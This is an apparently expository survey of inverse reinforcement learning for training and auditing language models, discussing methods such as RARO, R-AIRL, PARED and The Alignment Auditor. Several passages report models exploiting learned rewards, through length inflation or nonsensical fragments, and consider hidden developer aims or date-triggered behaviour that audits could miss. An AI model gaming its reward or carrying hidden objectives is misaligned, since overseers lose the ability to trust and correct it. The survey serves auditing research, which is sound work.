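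Researchers apply IRL to text to train or audit language models. In training, they learn a reward from examples of good answers. In auditing, they use a finished model's answers to infer the objective its developers trained it to optimize.

### Learning a reward from example answers

The usual way to learn from example answers is supervised fine-tuning, a form of behaviour cloning that raises the probability of each token in an example given the text before it. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) connected behaviour cloning to IRL by rewriting one IRL method as next-token training plus a term that links the values of successive states.

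In newer methods, the model writes its own answers, and a learned reward scores them. Cai and colleagues' method, RARO, trains one language model as both a policy and a critic. The policy reasons about a question and then answers it. The critic compares that answer with an expert's and either tries to identify the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns reward for identifying the expert's answer, and the policy earns reward when the critic mistakes the policy's answer for the expert's.

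Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used worked solutions instead of bare answers. Their method, R-AIRL, trains a classifier to score each token in the context of the preceding text. The good examples are the expert's solutions and any of the model's own that reach the same final answer. The bad examples are the model's other solutions and expert solutions they deliberately corrupted. They describe this as learning without a verifier (a program that checks answers), although on a maths problem with a short answer, checking for agreement with the expert is nearly equivalent to using one.

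In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) aimed for a reward that people could interpret. Their method, PARED, describes each answer by eight features: its length, its mix of topics, and ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. A simple classifier then separates the demonstrations from the model's answers using these features, their squares and their products. GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, half for adults and half for children.

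The table compares the three methods with supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. The first two rows and the GSM8K and MMLU-Pro rows show accuracy. The other rows show how often a language model judged the answer better than an expert's poem or the original model's answer.

| Method and model | Task | Supervised fine-tuning | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARO, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Countdown number puzzles | 40.7% | 54.4% |
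| RARO, Qwen2.5 7B | DeepMath problems | 42.3% | 57.5% |
| RARO, Qwen2.5 7B | Poems | 5.9% | 25.0% |
| R-AIRL, Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K school maths | 70.1% | 85.8% |
| R-AIRL, Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro science questions | 47.2% | 43.3% |
| PARED, Qwen2.5 3B | Chat, 4,000 demonstrations | 79.0% | 85.8% |
| PARED, Qwen2.5 3B | Chat, 500 demonstrations | 57.9% | 65.5% |

The PARED figures are for a model that first had supervised fine-tuning. Without that step, PARED reached a lower percentage than fine-tuning alone with 4,000 demonstrations (72.1%) but a higher one with 500 (64.6%).

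These gains are real but uneven. R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and task. With its most reliable setting, which scores only the last token, it gained 14 to 16 points on school maths but less than 2 points in its other four wins. RARO came close to training with a verifier on Countdown (57.7%) but not on DeepMath (66.2%). The models are small by current standards. Many of the "experts" are larger language models, so the results show less about inferring what people want than the word "experts" suggests.

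RARO's success also depends on details of its training. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it reached 41.3% accuracy on DeepMath. Accuracy fell to between 35.4% and 36.9%, about the level of fine-tuning alone (35.7%), when Cai and colleagues removed the critic's reasoning, its side-by-side comparison or its store of past answers. Without the store of past answers, the policy cycles through a few tricks that the critic has forgotten, much as a robot's classifier forgets about falls once the robot walks well.

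A more capable judge may make some of this unnecessary. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, trained a separate language model to estimate the probability that a single answer came from the reference set, and used this probability as the only reward. On four-digit multiplication, judges with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters did as well as a verifier. On a harder task, writing arithmetic expressions in code, a 32-billion-parameter judge did better than the verifier after 4,000 training steps, although the runs with a verifier were shorter. The judge was given only final answers, so the model had to work out its own reasoning.

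### Scoring each step

R-AIRL can also score every token, which might show where a solution goes wrong. Fanconi and colleagues took correct solutions to school maths problems, changed one number or operator in each, and looked for the largest drop in the score. The drop was within one token of the error 48% to 66% of the time, depending on the model, compared with about 12% by chance. The paper's headline figure of 86.1% uses a wider margin, and chance would give 56% with that margin. The researchers trained the classifier on deliberately corrupted solutions, so mistakes that models make naturally may be harder to find.

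The scores did much worse as a training signal. Qwen2.5 reached only 38.4% on GSM8K when its reward was the average score over all tokens. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to noise in the token-level scores, but averaging the scores may also be a cause. Each score is in effect a forecast of whether the whole solution is good, so a sharp fall is a sensible sign of an error. Rewarding the average forecast, however, isn't potential shaping and can change which solution earns the most reward.

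Reranking produced the paper's largest gain in this failed model. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 solutions raised its accuracy by 17.4 points, to 55.7%, still well below that of supervised fine-tuning. The same method raised the accuracy of the model trained on the last token's score by 3 points, to 88.8%.

### Demonstrators who each know one tool

Text demonstrations can also be mostly wrong. Kim and colleagues developed a method for learning from suboptimal experts that relies on declared limits on how far each expert falls short. They tested it on arithmetic problems that require one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "multiply". Each of five simulated demonstrators knew how to use one tool and made dummy calls in place of the other four. The researchers added a scoring layer to Qwen2.5 1.5B and measured how often the model ranked a correct answer above one with at most one error.

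Kim and colleagues' method ranked the correct answer higher 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. A maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3%, worse than the 50% expected from a constant reward. With all five demonstrators, four out of five calls for any given tool are wrong, so the maximum-entropy method tends to reward mistakes. This is good evidence that the declared limits help, but the experiment tested only ranking. They did not train a model on the reward or compare it with supervised fine-tuning.

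### When the reward stops adapting

RARO and PARED keep updating the reward as the model changes, so good results don't show that the reward would work for a new policy. To test PARED without these updates, Wiliński and colleagues fitted its classifier once, froze it, and used it as the reward to train the fine-tuned model. The average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, and the win rate fell from 79.0% to 58.1%. After this training, the frozen classifier would score a random expert answer above a random model answer only about 8% of the time.

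PARED's readable form helped to explain this failure. The weights on length were positive for both audiences, so longer answers tended to score higher. When the researchers removed length from the features, training on a frozen reward gave a win rate of 83.7%, almost the same as training with reward updates. This is one of the few cases where researchers could identify both a fault and a remedy by reading a learned reward, though the fault was simple. The ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness would be harder to check, because another language model produces them.

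It is also unclear how much the inferred weights contribute beyond the choice of features. Wiliński and colleagues tried weighting the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings equally and training the fine-tuned model on the average. This was worse than PARED for Qwen (73.8% against 85.8%) but better for Gemma, another small model (75.9% against 61.8%), even though PARED inferred its weights from 4,000 demonstrations.

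Fanconi and colleagues found that rewards learned with one model could help choose among another model's answers, with gains in all 18 combinations they tested. This result is encouraging, but choosing among existing answers is an easier test than training a model on the reward.

### Reconstructing a model's training reward

An audit treats the trained model as the expert whose reward is to be inferred. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. The training reward came from a toxicity classifier, so they knew what the audit should find. They then paired non-toxic outputs from the trained model with toxic outputs from the original one, and fitted a reward that scores the non-toxic output in each pair higher. The fitted reward is a single linear layer on top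 of the original model's internal representation of the text.

They measured accuracy by using the reward to sort 500 held-out sentences into toxic and non-toxic. It sorted 84.2% correctly for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger. The abstract reports up to 85% accuracy "in predicting human preferences", but the test used labelled sentences, not people's choices between answers. The recovered rewards also classified the sentences slightly better than the true reward did, which means they corrected some of its mistakes and so were not faithful copies of it.

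A more serious problem is that the auditors' choice of pairs determined the result. If every preferred text is non-toxic and every rejected text is toxic, a classifier will learn to detect toxicity whatever else the model learned in training.

They also trained the original models on the recovered rewards. On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the smaller model's rate of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% when trained on the true reward. The larger model's rate fell from 23.7% to 22.3%, compared with 22.2% for the true reward. The smaller model's result is useful evidence, but the larger model's means little because even the true reward barely changed that model.

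Much ambiguity about the reward remained. Joselowitz and colleagues saved the inferred reward after each of 60 passes through the data and compared eight versions that classified text about equally well. Some gave large penalties for toxic text, while others gave large rewards for non-toxic text. The researchers regard this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits a task. That may help someone who wants a new reward, but an auditor has no basis for deciding which reward the original developer used.

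### The Alignment Auditor

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) addressed this ambiguity by estimating a probability distribution over rewards. They treat each answer as one action and score it with a weighted sum of features from the model's internal representation. For each prompt, they compare an answer from the trained model with one from the original model. As in preference-based reward learning, the probability that the trained model's answer is better rises with the difference in reward. They start with a bell-shaped prior on each weight and update the distribution in five rounds, each using a fifth of the data.

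For models trained to be less toxic, the average reward was higher for the trained model's answer than for the original's in 75.2% of test pairs with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 77.3% with an 8-billion-parameter one. For models trained to be helpful, the figures were 72.5% and 72.9%. We shouldn't expect 100%, because the two models' answers are sometimes equally good. The predicted probabilities were well calibrated, typically within about 4 percentage points of the observed frequencies.

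Bou, Patel and colleagues take the narrowing of the distribution over the five rounds as evidence that they had reduced the ambiguity. This is doubtful because their approximation describes each weight's uncertainty separately. Suppose two features always change together, their weights each have a standard deviation of 1 before any data, and the data fix the sum of the weights to within about 0.1. Either weight can still rise if the other falls, so the correct standard deviation for each is about 0.71. An approximation of this kind gives about 0.1, which makes the weights look well determined even though behaviour can't separate them.

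Their strongest evidence comes from training the original model on the inferred reward. When the reward was inferred from two or more rounds of data, the new model's toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. With only one round, the model exploited the reward by producing nonsensical fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words. Accuracy on pairs might not have revealed this problem, because in a separate comparison, inference in one round ranked 76.0% of pairs correctly and inference in five rounds ranked 75.2%.

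### How much an audit needs to recover

Both audits tested the inferred reward mainly on the same kind of text they inferred it from. Suppose a developer trains a model to avoid toxic language and also to recommend the developer's own phones. If the auditors use only prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the inferred reward could closely match the toxicity reward but miss the reward for recommending phones. The training experiments don't rule this out, because they used similar prompts and kept the new model close to the original.

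An audit may not need the exact reward, though. If the auditor only wants to know which of two answers to a prompt the training favoured, the unknown constant for each prompt doesn't matter. An auditor who can read both models' probabilities can get this ranking from the formula above without fitting a reward, assuming that training came close to its optimum. IRL is more useful when the auditor can see only the answers, or wants a summary that extends to new ones. In these two studies the summary is not very readable, because the features are unnamed coordinates of an internal representation.

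An auditor might instead want to know where not to trust the inferred reward. Bou, Patel and colleagues planted irrelevant keywords in some prompts and checked whether the reward's uncertainty was higher for the resulting answers. An affected answer had higher uncertainty than a normal one 86% to 88% of the time. The score from an ordinary toxicity classifier separated the two only 55% to 58% of the time. In the phone example, an auditor who saw high uncertainty on questions about phones could collect more answers to such questions.

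Flagging answers by the reward's uncertainty is probably the most practical part of the method, but it detects unfamiliar text rather than unfamiliar aims. The paper reports a correlation of 0.989 between the reward's uncertainty and an answer's distance from the training data. A high correlation is expected, because with a linear reward and standardised features the uncertainty is itself a weighted measure of that distance. If a hidden aim affected answers only when a prompt mentioned a certain date, those answers could look ordinary and not be flagged.

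In both studies, the researchers knew which reward the models had been trained on. In a harder test, the auditors would not know the reward and would have to predict the models' choices on a different kind of prompt.
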